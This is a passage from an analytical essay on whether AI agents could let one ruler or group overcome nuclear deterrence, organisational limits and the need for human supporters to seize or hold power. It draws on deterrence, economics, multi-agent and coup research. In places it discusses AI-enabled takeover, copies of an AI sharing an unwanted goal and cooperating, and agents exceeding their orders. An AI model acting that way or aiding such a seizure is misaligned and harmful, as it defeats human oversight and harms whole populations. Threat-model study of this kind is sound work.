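Gottemoeller finds the same pattern elsewhere. Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Iran, Hezbollah and the Houthis have since fired missiles at it, and in March 2026 Iran targeted the Dimona reactor, which produces Israel's plutonium. India and Pakistan struck deep inside each other's territory in May 2025, in their most serious fighting since 1999. None of these attackers seemed to take the risk of nuclear retaliation very seriously.

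But none of these attackers was trying to conquer a nuclear-armed state. Ukraine wanted to stop bombers that were attacking its cities, and Iran was retaliating in a war that Israel and the United States had begun in February. In Fearon's auction, the nuclear power had too little at stake in each case to make a high bid. Ukraine did hold part of Russia's Kursk region for some months from August 2024, so even the territory of a nuclear great power can be a battlefield, but Ukraine had no prospect of overthrowing the Russian government. Gottemoeller herself accepts that the traditional theory still holds between Russia and NATO. NATO has increased its aid to Ukraine in careful steps, and Russia attacks Western weapons shipments only after they have crossed into Ukraine. D'Ambruoso (2023), in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, had already argued against analysts who thought that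 nuclear weapons no longer restrained states much.

The Ukrainian operation is more worrying because it suggests that an attacker could wear down a rival's nuclear forces in steps, each too small to justify retaliation. Ukraine destroyed ten of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with cheap conventional weapons, and Russia did not treat this as grounds for nuclear war. But those bombers are a small part of Russia's nuclear forces, which have about 4,000 warheads and include submarines and land-based missiles, so the operation shows only that a state may tolerate the first step.

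The war in Ukraine also shows how nuclear weapons can help a conqueror. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, calls Russia's 2022 invasion a failure of deterrence by the United States, NATO and Ukraine, though he counts Ukraine's remaining unconquered as a success. NATO's caution protected Russia as well as Europe, because Western governments were willing to send weapons but not armies. Iraq had no such protection when it occupied Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition drove it out. A nuclear arsenal may thus help a state take over non-nuclear neighbours by keeping other countries out of the war.

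### Whether nuclear weapons win concessions

If nuclear weapons gave their owners great power over everyone else, a state might dominate the world without conquering it. The best-known test of whether they do is Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), which they extended in *Standoffs* (2017), a book chapter. They studied compellent threats, in which a state demands that another change something and threatens force if it refuses. Deterrent threats, by contrast, are meant to keep an opponent from changing things.

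Their dataset contains 210 such threats made between 1918 and 2001. Several states sometimes made a threat together, so the dataset has 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. The dataset excludes demands between states already at war. A threat counts as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. The 1991 Gulf War therefore counts as a failure of coercion, because Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight.

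| Outcome | Nuclear-armed challengers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threat succeeded | 20% | 32% (challengers without nuclear weapons) |
| Threat succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
| Predicted success, other factors held equal | 29% | 41% (challengers without nuclear weapons) |
| Predicted success against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% (challengers without nuclear weapons) |
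| Challenger made a show of force | 78% | 74% (challengers without nuclear weapons) |

Nuclear-armed states thus did no better, and possibly worse. The gap between 29% and 41% is not statistically significant once the model controls for conventional strength, past conflict, the stakes and shows of force. The result was the same when the analysis counted warheads instead of recording only who had them, and when it treated partial compliance as success. Nuclear weapons also did not make challengers noticeably bolder. If leaders often used the risk of nuclear war to get their way, we would expect nuclear-armed challengers to make shows of force more often than the table shows.

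Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by arguing that challengers usually want something their armies could seize, such as a town or an island, which a nuclear explosion might destroy. Carrying out the threat would also bring sanctions, isolation and hostile alliances, while the challenger's own survival is seldom in danger. All but four of the failed threats they list targeted states without nuclear weapons. For example, the United States could not make Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979, and South Africa could not make Lesotho or Zambia stop supporting rebels.

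Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear powers fail more often because they pick harder fights. They found that 51% of the demands by nuclear powers concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of those by other states. This is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because territory is a crude measure of how much a target cares. A dispute over a few hostages, for example, can matter enormously to a revolutionary government.

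Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more of them was more likely to win. He called his finding "strong and unambiguous" on the blog Duck of Minerva and defended the crisis data behind it. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85% of the crises in that dataset contain no coercive threat. The dataset records the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo, for instance, as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country threatened the other.

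Both sides measured the effect of owning nuclear weapons, not of threatening to use them. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which about 30% succeeded. The plausible successes are the American threat against Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, in which both sides gained something, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. Ten cases are far too few for a reliable success rate, but they do show that nuclear blackmail can sometimes work.

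Downes and Glaser also explain why results vary so much. A government that expects a nuclear threat can stay out of the crisis, so those that go ahead tend to be committed, and the balance of weapons is a poor predictor of who will win. A government that does not know about the weapon cannot make that choice. Japan entered the war without expecting an atomic bomb and had to reconsider everything after the United States used one. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), keeps this distinction. The appearance of an AI-designed weapon without warning would resemble Japan's case more than the embassy crisis in Iran, so the low average success rates may understate what a surprise advantage could achieve.

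The figures still pose a problem for the last step of the argument. An attacker that removed every rival's arsenal would have a worldwide nuclear monopoly, but nuclear monopolies have not reliably produced obedience. The leaders Sechser and Fuhrmann studied had limited aims and feared the consequences of using the bomb. A ruler with unlimited aims and no such fear might coerce others more successfully, but would still need armies or local collaborators to govern the places that submitted.

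### Other explanations for the decline of conquest

Nuclear weapons cannot directly explain why states without them have kept their independence. One explanation, from Mark Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), is that governments came to regard taking territory by force as illegitimate and wrote this into the United Nations Charter and many regional agreements. Zacher found that about 80% of wars over territory before 1945 ended with some territory changing hands, compared with about 30% afterwards. He attributed the change partly to the destructiveness of modern war and partly to the belief of Western democracies that forcible border changes were wrong.

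Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) corrects this picture with a fuller list of attempted conquests. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area quickly, choosing places with few inhabitants or no garrison, and hoped to avoid war. A general belief that conquest is wrong should have reduced small seizures as well as large ones, so this pattern suggests that governments are mostly trying to avoid a large war.

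The deterrent to conquest need not be nuclear. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons were not crucial to the stability of the postwar world, because the memory of the Second World War and the destructiveness of conventional weapons would have kept the major powers at peace without them. He compared nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and another world war to a jump from the fifth. The higher jump is more terrifying, but anyone who enjoys life will avoid both.

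Jervis thought the comparison was misleading. The regimes that started the Second World War perished, but most of their people survived and many later prospered, and the Allies were not destroyed. With conventional weapons, at least one side can hope to come out ahead. An attacker may also hope to win fast enough to avoid the worst losses, as Germany did in 1939 and 1940 and Israel did in 1967. Russia's attempt to take Kyiv within days in 2022 supports Jervis. Russia's leaders knew the history of the Second World War well and still believed they could quickly defeat a neighbour without nuclear weapons.

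The difficulty of occupation also discourages conquest. Schelling wrote that brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration, and thought it virtually out of the question that the United States could conquer Russia and use its economy except by threatening disaster. Jervis remarks that modern societies may be even harder to conquer than modern governments, because a victor needs a great deal of civilian cooperation to reach many of his goals. A conqueror may manage to exploit oil fields with guards and hired engineers, but needs millions of people to go to work to keep a city productive. This explanation connects premise 2 to premise 1, since it makes the difficulty of governing a reason not to conquer. AI agents that did the work of a hostile population could weaken that reason without affecting nuclear weapons.

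The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because nuclear weapons, the United Nations Charter, the memory of the Second World War and the division of the world between two superpowers all date from 1945. Waltz once considered that division the main cause of peace. The explanations also apply to different cases. Nuclear weapons are the strongest single reason not to attack the homeland of Russia, China or the United States, because nothing else makes the attacker's defeat so certain. Non-nuclear states outside any alliance are safe mainly for other reasons. An actor who overcame nuclear deterrence would remove the main obstacle to subduing the nine nuclear-armed governments, but would still face resistance from more than 180 others.

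### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly tests whether sole possession of nuclear weapons is enough to rule the world. The United States may have held back for the reasons Bostrom gives, but it may also have been unable to rule the world had it tried.

When only the United States had atomic bombs, they were much less decisive than the word "monopoly" suggests. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) reports that the country had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in July 1948. None of them was ready for use, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or keep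 its army from advancing quickly into western Europe.

That army gave the Soviet Union its own means of retaliation. Hermann writes that in these years the Red Army, rather than Soviet atomic weapons, constrained the United States. It could overrun Paris even though the Soviet Union could not destroy New York. Jervis agrees with Mueller that the United States was deterred from trying to liberate eastern Europe even during its nuclear monopoly. Conventional forces can therefore deter a nuclear attack if they threaten something the attacker values, which weakens the claim that only nuclear weapons can stop a superior power.

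The United States had also given up much of the army that a conquest would have needed. Its armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, because soldiers and voters wanted the war to be over. It could have destroyed Soviet cities with bombs, but it would have needed soldiers to occupy and govern them. American leaders also felt less pressure to act because they expected the monopoly to last years longer than it did. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

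The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that sole possession of a revolutionary weapon does not lead automatically to conquest. It does not show what would happen if the monopolist had thousands of weapons ready for use, or if it had a different kind of ruler. Later American superiority only partly fills the first gap, because the Soviet Union had some bombs by then. As for the second, Truman had to face Congress, voters and soldiers who wanted to go home, and his country was already the richest and safest in the world. A dictator with the same fifty bombs would still have had to deal with the Red Army, but one with a large arsenal and an army of machines would not have faced the limits that mattered most in 1948.

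## Whether AI agents would remove the costs of large organisations

A dictator with an army of machines would also need an administration to supply it and to govern what it conquered. According to premise 3, AI agents could run that administration without the waste that comes with size in human organisations. Disloyal officials, distorted orders and missing local knowledge contributed to that waste, and AI agents may reduce some of these problems more than others.

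### Copies without rival interests

Wei Dai begins *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* with the benefits of size. A larger firm can spread its fixed costs over more sales, and even a merger of two monopolies can increase output. Suppose one monopoly produces ore at no cost and sells it to another, which turns each unit of ore into a unit of steel with no further costs. Customers buy 100 − p units of steel at a price of p. If each firm maximises its own profit, ore costs 50, steel costs 75 and customers buy 25 units. A merged firm would supply its steelworks with ore for free, charge 50 for steel and sell 50 units. Its profit would be 2,500, compared with a combined 1,875 for the two separate firms.

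Firms nevertheless stop growing at some point. Wei Dai argues that this is because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, largely because their interests differ. Managers audit employees who might cheat, and departments hide bad news from the office that sets their budgets. If all the workers were copies of one AGI, each trying to do what the chief executive wants, a company would avoid almost all of these costs. Head office could ask a copy what it knew, and the copy would have no reason to lie. The company would then keep benefiting from greater size, with little to offset the gains. Wei Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run a whole economy.

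A commenter under the post pointed out that Bostrom had made much the same point in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom also wrote that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

The argument holds only if the agents are copies of a single system. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, commented on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that advanced AI might instead consist of many separate services, each built for one task, and that principal-agent problems would probably remain between them. Wei Dai agreed. A government that bought its tax agents from one company and its police agents from another could have this problem.

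Shah's main objection was that loyal workers can still lack information. At the large companies where he had worked, he did not feel that his interests conflicted with the company's, but the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily. Copies of an AGI would also have to learn the plan, and explaining it fully to every copy could take a lot of resources.

Wei Dai replied with the economist Robin Hanson's idea that each division of a company could operate like a separate firm, while the chief executive looked for rare opportunities to gain by coordinating them. Few workers would then need to know the whole plan. Shah worried that if each division became a monopoly, the company would have no alternative when a division was inefficient. By the end of the discussion, he was more convinced that conflicting interests were a bigger problem than the others. Wei Dai remained somewhat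 doubtful because Hanson had said, without explaining why, that even people with identical values can coordinate quite poorly.

Kings who left most decisions to their governors used something like Hanson's divisions, and their main risk was rebellion. Loyal copies might therefore help an empire more than a company.

### A company run by one mind

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) extends the idea to a company in which AI does every job. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of the AI could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every change to the company's software. The number of copies would depend only on how many chips Google gave them.

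Patel's answer to Shah's objection is that the copies would send what they learned back to a central AI, partly by exchanging models' internal numerical representations instead of written reports. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", but suggests in a footnote that a limited channel might sometimes be better because it forces the sender to compress information into something useful.

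Whole organisations could also be copied. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that outstanding companies do not clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. A conqueror with suitable agents could copy an administration that had worked in one province and install it in the next. Unlike the Spaniards in Mexico, he would not have to leave the old rulers in place for lack of administrators.

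Patel does not conclude that one firm must absorb the economy. Following Branwen, he argues that internal planning needs an outside test of success, which profit and loss provide for a company. A firm that grows too large may optimise for things its customers do not want. This would be a particular problem for a world ruler, who would have no competitors or foreign states to compare his performance with. Patel is only "25% sure" that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

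### Local knowledge at the centre

Hayek thought that a central planner could not obtain most of the knowledge an economy needs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could change this by turning local people's knowledge into data that a head office can store and copy, and by enabling the head office to process much more of that data. For example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from its sales records.

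The model behind their argument compares local and central ownership, for example in a chain of cafés. Ownership matters because contracts cannot cover everything. A manager who owns her café gains more from learning what the neighbourhood likes. As long as only she has this knowledge, central ownership weakens her incentive to learn without improving headquarters' incentives, so local ownership works better. Once AI can record and transfer the knowledge, headquarters can own both the café and the information, and can coordinate the café with the rest of the chain.

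Let N be the number of cafés, K the number that headquarters has the capacity to coordinate, and a the share of the return on her effort that a manager could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is better if coordination multiplies the return on effort by more than

(N/K) · [1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

Suppose there are a hundred cafés and a is 0.2. The return on effort has to rise about twelvefold if headquarters can coordinate only ten of them, but only by about 20% if it can coordinate all of them. Loyalty makes much less difference. Setting a to zero, which is a rough way to represent AI managers who work hard without owning anything, lowers the twelvefold threshold only to tenfold. Even if a started at its maximum of one, setting it to zero would only halve the threshold. In this model, the ability to process information matters more than loyalty, as Shah originally suspected.

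Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Firms with a single shop accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977, but only about a third in 2007. These examples show that better information can move decisions to the centre. But governments seldom have a measure of success as clear as a cookie shop's daily sales.

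They also describe cases in which local decisions would still be better. Machine learning deals well with common situations but can fail in rare ones for which it has little data. Local decision-makers also have an advantage when conditions change quickly. Rebellions are rare and fast-moving, so a distant central AI might be least reliable during the events that most threaten its ruler.

Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move from the centre to local decision-makers. In a franchise, much of the expertise in marketing and supply is at headquarters, while a manual already covers many local decisions. AI could give the owner of one restaurant the forecasting skills of a large chain and make the chain unnecessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect the gains from coordination to favour centralisation when local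 decisions depend heavily on one another.

Goldfarb's possibility implies that an empire's provinces might no longer need the capital's experts. A governor with good AI agents could collect taxes, run courts and plan a defence without them, which would make independence more practical. Whether he could get such agents depends partly on who controls access.

### The control-loss example with better subordinates

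In Williamson's model, each subordinate carries out a share α of a superior's intention. If α is 0.90, only 0.90^6, or 53%, of an order's intention survives in an organisation with seven levels. If AI agents were more faithful and raised α to 0.99, 0.99^6, or 94%, would survive.

The effect on the hypothetical firm's most profitable size is much larger. With seven levels, the firm lost money when α was 0.90. If α is 0.99 and everything else stays the same, each of its million workers produces useful output worth 1.88 wages at a cost of 1.18, and the firm makes a profit of about 706,000 wages. The most profitable number of levels rises from five to 53, which would require 10^52 workers, more than there are atoms in the Earth. Control loss would no longer limit the firm, because it would run out of customers, energy and chips long before it reached that size.

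AI managers could also help by supervising more subordinates. If each directed a hundred instead of ten, an organisation with a million workers would need four levels instead of seven. An order would then pass through three steps, and 73% of its intention would reach the workers even if α were 0.90.

However, α is an average, and two organisations with the same average can fail differently. A careless clerk in a ministry mishandles only his own files, but if a million copies of one AI share a fault, they all mishandle the same kind of file. Having more copies check the work may not help. Suppose that each of five agents gets one case in ten wrong and that the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.9% of cases. If all five fail on the same cases, it is wrong in 10%. If half of each agent's mistakes are common to all five, it is still wrong in about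 5%.

This matters for designs such as the one in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which is meant to achieve reliability through redundancy and consensus. An actor could reduce the problem by using several different models, but would then lose some of the benefit of having copies with the same aims. However, an engineer who finds a fault shared by the copies can correct it in all of them at once, while a human civil service would have to retrain its staff.

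### How teams of agents perform

Patel and Wei Dai are describing future systems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing ones, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each of up to four agents. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, one agent divided the work and coordinated the others. In decentralised teams, the agents discussed the problem among themselves, and hybrid teams combined central direction with discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total number of working steps, so the members of a team had to share the steps that a single agent could use alone.

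The table shows five of the six sets of tasks. Changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis is an increase from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Weakest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Finding information across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
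| Common office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

In the sixth set, which included system administration, independent agents did 1.7% better than a single agent, while centralised teams did 19.2% worse. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

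Records of the work help explain the differences. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effects on operations. The Minecraft tasks could not be usefully divided in this way. A single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stones and finished in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to make the wall, although only the third job was needed.

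The agents were all working on the same task and had no budgets or careers to protect, so their losses look more like the result of the communication overhead Shah described than of rival interests. Centralised teams processed 285% more text than a single agent, and hybrid teams 515% more. The copies Patel describes might avoid much of this overhead if they could merge what they had learned, but the teams in the experiment had to exchange messages.

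Kim and colleagues also found that errors caused 17.2 times as much extra work in independent teams as in a single agent, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams. These figures are weaker evidence for central supervision than they seem, because they estimate wasted effort rather than failed tasks. Teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and the measure of wasted effort did not significantly predict success once the analysis included the other features of a team.

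A team's advantage tended to disappear on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Today's models are considerably stronger than those in this study, so if that pattern still holds, extra agents would now help on fewer tasks. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat the strength of single agents as a reason to expect more centralisation. If one agent can do the work of a department, the organisation needs fewer members and levels, and has less to coordinate.

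Results from teams of four are also weak evidence about a ministry. On two of the six sets, each arrangement attempted only 20 tasks, and a statistical model fitted to all the results explained less than half of the variation in performance. Moreover, much government work consists of separate cases. A tax office could give a million returns to a million agents that never need to communicate. Premise 3 is most plausible for this kind of work, and less so for work like supplying a moving army, where each decision changes what the other departments should do.

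### Agents as subordinates

Research suggests that teams of AI agents fail because of ordinary organisational problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues, who examined more than 1,600 records of teams working in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. In some, agents misunderstood one another or worked towards conflicting objectives. In others, nobody checked the result properly, and an error passed from agent to agent. The researchers concluded that better models would not be enough, because an organisation of capable members can still fail if its structure is bad.

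*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 150 tasks. Some agents ignored the task or their assigned role, repeated steps or lost track of earlier information. The researchers tried clearer roles and better coordination, but these did not solve the problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, and that some of these failures can be more common among agents.

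*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) suggests that such failures can be difficult to repair because they can have several interacting causes, and correcting one instruction may leave the other causes in place. The study covers a limited set of models and team designs, and it calls for tests in more open-ended settings.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* also distinguishes between agents that fail because they are unreliable and agents that fail because they skilfully pursue their own goals. Unreliable agents lower α, while agents with their own goals bring back the principal-agent problem that Wei Dai's copies are supposed to remove. He assumes that each copy tries to do what its principal wants. If developers cannot ensure this, copying makes matters worse, because every copy could share the same unwanted goal and cooperate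 with the others as easily as loyal copies would.

The share of tasks an AI agent completes is a poor guide to its value as an official, because it does not measure how serious the failures are. A ruler might tolerate agents that sometimes lose a file, but would have more trouble with agents that exceeded their orders while running a police force, since he would have to answer for what they did.

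### The person at the top

Patel thinks the principal-agent problem would disappear inside an automated firm, but he concedes in a footnote that it would get worse between the firm and its shareholders, who would still know roughly nothing while the AI running the company knew everything. A ruler who relied on a central AI would be in the shareholders' position.

In Williamson's model, the step from the ruler to the first AI would have its own α. Suppose it is only 0.7, because the ruler leaves things out or cannot tell whether the AI has understood him. Even if every later step has an α of 0.99, only 67% of his intention reaches the bottom of a seven-level organisation. Better agents at the lower levels could not raise this above 70%.

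Checking the results has a similar limit. A ruler who worked sixteen hours a day and spent one minute on each decision could review 960 a day. If a million agents each made one important decision a day, he would see fewer than one in a thousand. He could let other AI systems choose which decisions to show him, but he would then depend on their judgement. If they were copies of the agents under review, they might miss the same mistakes.

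A small group could divide the reviewing, or a state could use many thousands of human inspectors, but either would bring back some of the conflicting interests that the copies had removed. One person at the top would avoid those conflicts but could review the least.

### Choosing for one person and for many

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a very capable AI could not overcome certain limits on collective choice. Suppose three members of a ruling council must choose between policies A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no AI, however intelligent, could derive a consistent majority ranking from their preferences.

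Fearon cites two theorems that generalise the problem. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The conditions are that the group ranks one option above another whenever all its members do, that its ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two, and that no single member always gets his way. Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, any voting rule that can produce three or more outcomes either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misstating his preferences.

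Dictatorship is an exception to both theorems. If only one person's preferences count, his ranking is the group's ranking, and he gains nothing by misreporting it. Fearon's point therefore applies fully to a democratic state and to a small group whose members disagree, but hardly at all to one person with obedient agents. This gives a single ruler an advantage over a committee with the same technology.

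This advantage does not extend to problems that depend on other people's preferences. Wei Dai gives the example of a monopolist who would like to charge each customer slightly less than the product is worth to them. Customers won't reveal this amount, so the monopolist sets one price and loses some sales. A ruler who wants to tax each province as heavily as it will bear has the same problem, because his subjects may still lie even if his AI copies are honest with one another. AI could estimate what people want from their behaviour, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that such predictions work less well for unusual preferences.

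### Factories and armies

Fearon also stresses how much work it takes to turn a good idea into a working capability. If an AI designs an excellent drone swarm, someone still has to build factories and set up production, which requires many small decisions. The armed forces then have to make thousands more before they can use the drones well. People and departments have conflicting preferences about these decisions, and each knows things the others do not.

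AI agents could make many of the decisions themselves, which weakens this objection, but they can save only the time that decisions take. If planning and approvals take three months of a two-year factory project, making them instant shortens the project by an eighth. Robots might also speed up construction, but someone has to build them first. Until then, the ruler depends on builders, suppliers and miners, whose interests differ from his. The savings Wei Dai describes apply only to the part of an organisation that consists of copies, and that part may remain small for some time in an army or an arms industry.

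### Whether rival states would copy the system

Wei Dai expects some governments to recognise the advantages of centralisation. They might nationalise their productive resources and put them all under one AGI that serves a supreme leader or a small, closely coordinated group. He thinks countries that refused would fall behind. He compares this with the period when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform the West and many Westerners supported central planning. He admits that the comparison is also a warning against predicting the future from theory.

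Shah asked how these countries would compete. A less efficient country does not disappear as a bankrupt company does, and its voters may care about things other than efficiency. He accepted that military competition would create pressure to centralise. He also thought the argument should worry people more about governments than companies, since existing institutions already limit the power of companies. The danger would come from a government that gained this power while its people lost control of the government.

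If Wei Dai is right that countries would have to centralise to keep up, the result would probably be several efficient states rather than one. One state would pull ahead only if it grew faster than its rivals could imitate it. Wei Dai quotes a paper by the researcher Carl Shulman, on software copies of human minds, that describes such a case. If those copies allowed an economy to double within weeks, a country that used them freely could quickly become stronger than all the countries that restricted them. If a state gained only a few per cent a year from better administration, its rivals would have decades to respond.

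## Whether a ruler would still need other people

Even efficient officials limit a ruler, because they can refuse orders. A general can keep his troops in their barracks, a tax collector can stop sending money, and either can support a rival. If AI agents and robots did this work instead, one person might be able to rule a state without anyone else's consent. Obedient machines would be enough for this, even if they were no more efficient than the people they replaced.

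### What supporters cost

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, S might be all the party's members and W a few hundred officials and generals.

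A leader with a small coalition can buy each member's support with money, land or jobs. Buying support becomes too expensive when the coalition is large, so the leader does better by providing things that benefit everyone, such as roads and courts. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson add that leaders who have to govern well to please their supporters also find it harder to stay in office.

A simplified calculation shows what loyalty costs. Suppose that the state's revenue is R and that a rival promises to spend all of it on his own coalition, which he will pick at random from the selectorate. A supporter who deserts the leader has a W/S chance of a place in that coalition, where he would receive R/W. Deserting is therefore worth R/S to him on average. The leader has to pay each of his W supporters slightly more than that, and keeps about

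R(1 − W/S).

Suppose a state has a billion dollars in revenue and a selectorate, the people with a say in choosing the leader, of 100,000. If the leader needs the support of 1,000 of them to stay in power, each supporter costs about $10,000 and the leader keeps 99% of the money. A leader who needs half of the selectorate keeps only 50%.

AI could lower the cost of keeping supporters loyal by replacing some of them. If machines took over the work of 900 of the 1,000 supporters, the total payment would fall from $10 million to $1 million. AI could also reduce supporters' pay before any of them lost their jobs. If AI systems could do their work, a rival would have many more candidates to choose from, which has the same effect as a larger selectorate. With ten times as many candidates, a deserter could expect only $1,000 from the rival, and the leader could cut each supporter's pay accordingly.

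These figures are only a rough indication of direction. According to *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, the two concepts are of doubtful use in authoritarian states where formal rules for transferring power are missing or make no difference. The size of either group is also hard to estimate in such states. In the theory, a commander with tanks near the palace counts as one person, though he matters more than a thousand party members.

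Rulers also need people to produce wealth. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which advanced AI and humanoid robots remove this need. A country's output, innovation and military power would no longer depend on its population, and its elite would have little reason to pay for schools or a basic income. He points out that industrial countries built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. A ruler who didn't fear revolution would lose that reason to provide welfare as well.

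Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison, because governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes often become less accountable. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The outcome Carvalho describes also requires AI to replace nearly all human work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose history of technology he discusses, expected AI to lower many people's wages without making workers unnecessary.

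### How officers decide whether to join a coup

A ruler's supporters can stage a coup as well as withdraw their help. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side he thinks the other officers will join. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

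Suppose an army has ten equally strong battalions, a side needs six of them to win, and each commander only wants to be on the winning side. The commanders will all join a coup if they expect each other to join, and all stay loyal if they expect each other to stay loyal, so the coup can succeed or fail without any difference in their opinion of the government.

The historian Danny Orbach reviews Singh's evidence in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often because generals are better placed to convince other officers that the outcome is already settled. Plotters seize broadcasting stations to create the same impression, and Singh thinks they should use the broadcasts to announce that they have won rather than to explain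 their grievances.

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow. They had much stronger forces than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters had no support and that their soldiers were leaving them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, a fear they would not have had with robots, so they cancelled the attack on the parliament building at the last moment and soon gave up.

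Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks it neglects what officers and civilians believe. In July 1944, both the German plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not act against Hitler while he was alive, so the plot collapsed once people learned he had survived. In Japan in February 1936, rebel officers held much of central Tokyo and seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters broadcast from a television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

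All three coups failed because soldiers or civilians regarded someone else as the rightful authority. An army of machines that took orders from one person would not react to an emperor's command or a crowd in the street unless its designers had built it to.

A partly automated army would also change the commanders' calculations. Suppose the president decides to abolish the legislature, and robots loyal to him make up three of the ten battalions. He needs only three of the seven human commanders for a majority, and since all seven know this, they have more reason to expect him to win. Officers who wanted to stop him would need six of the seven. If robots make up six battalions, he needs no human commanders at all.

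### Staff who would not refuse

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three developments that could let one person or a small group take over a state, including an established democracy. They assume that AI surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems, and that robots can do a soldier's work.

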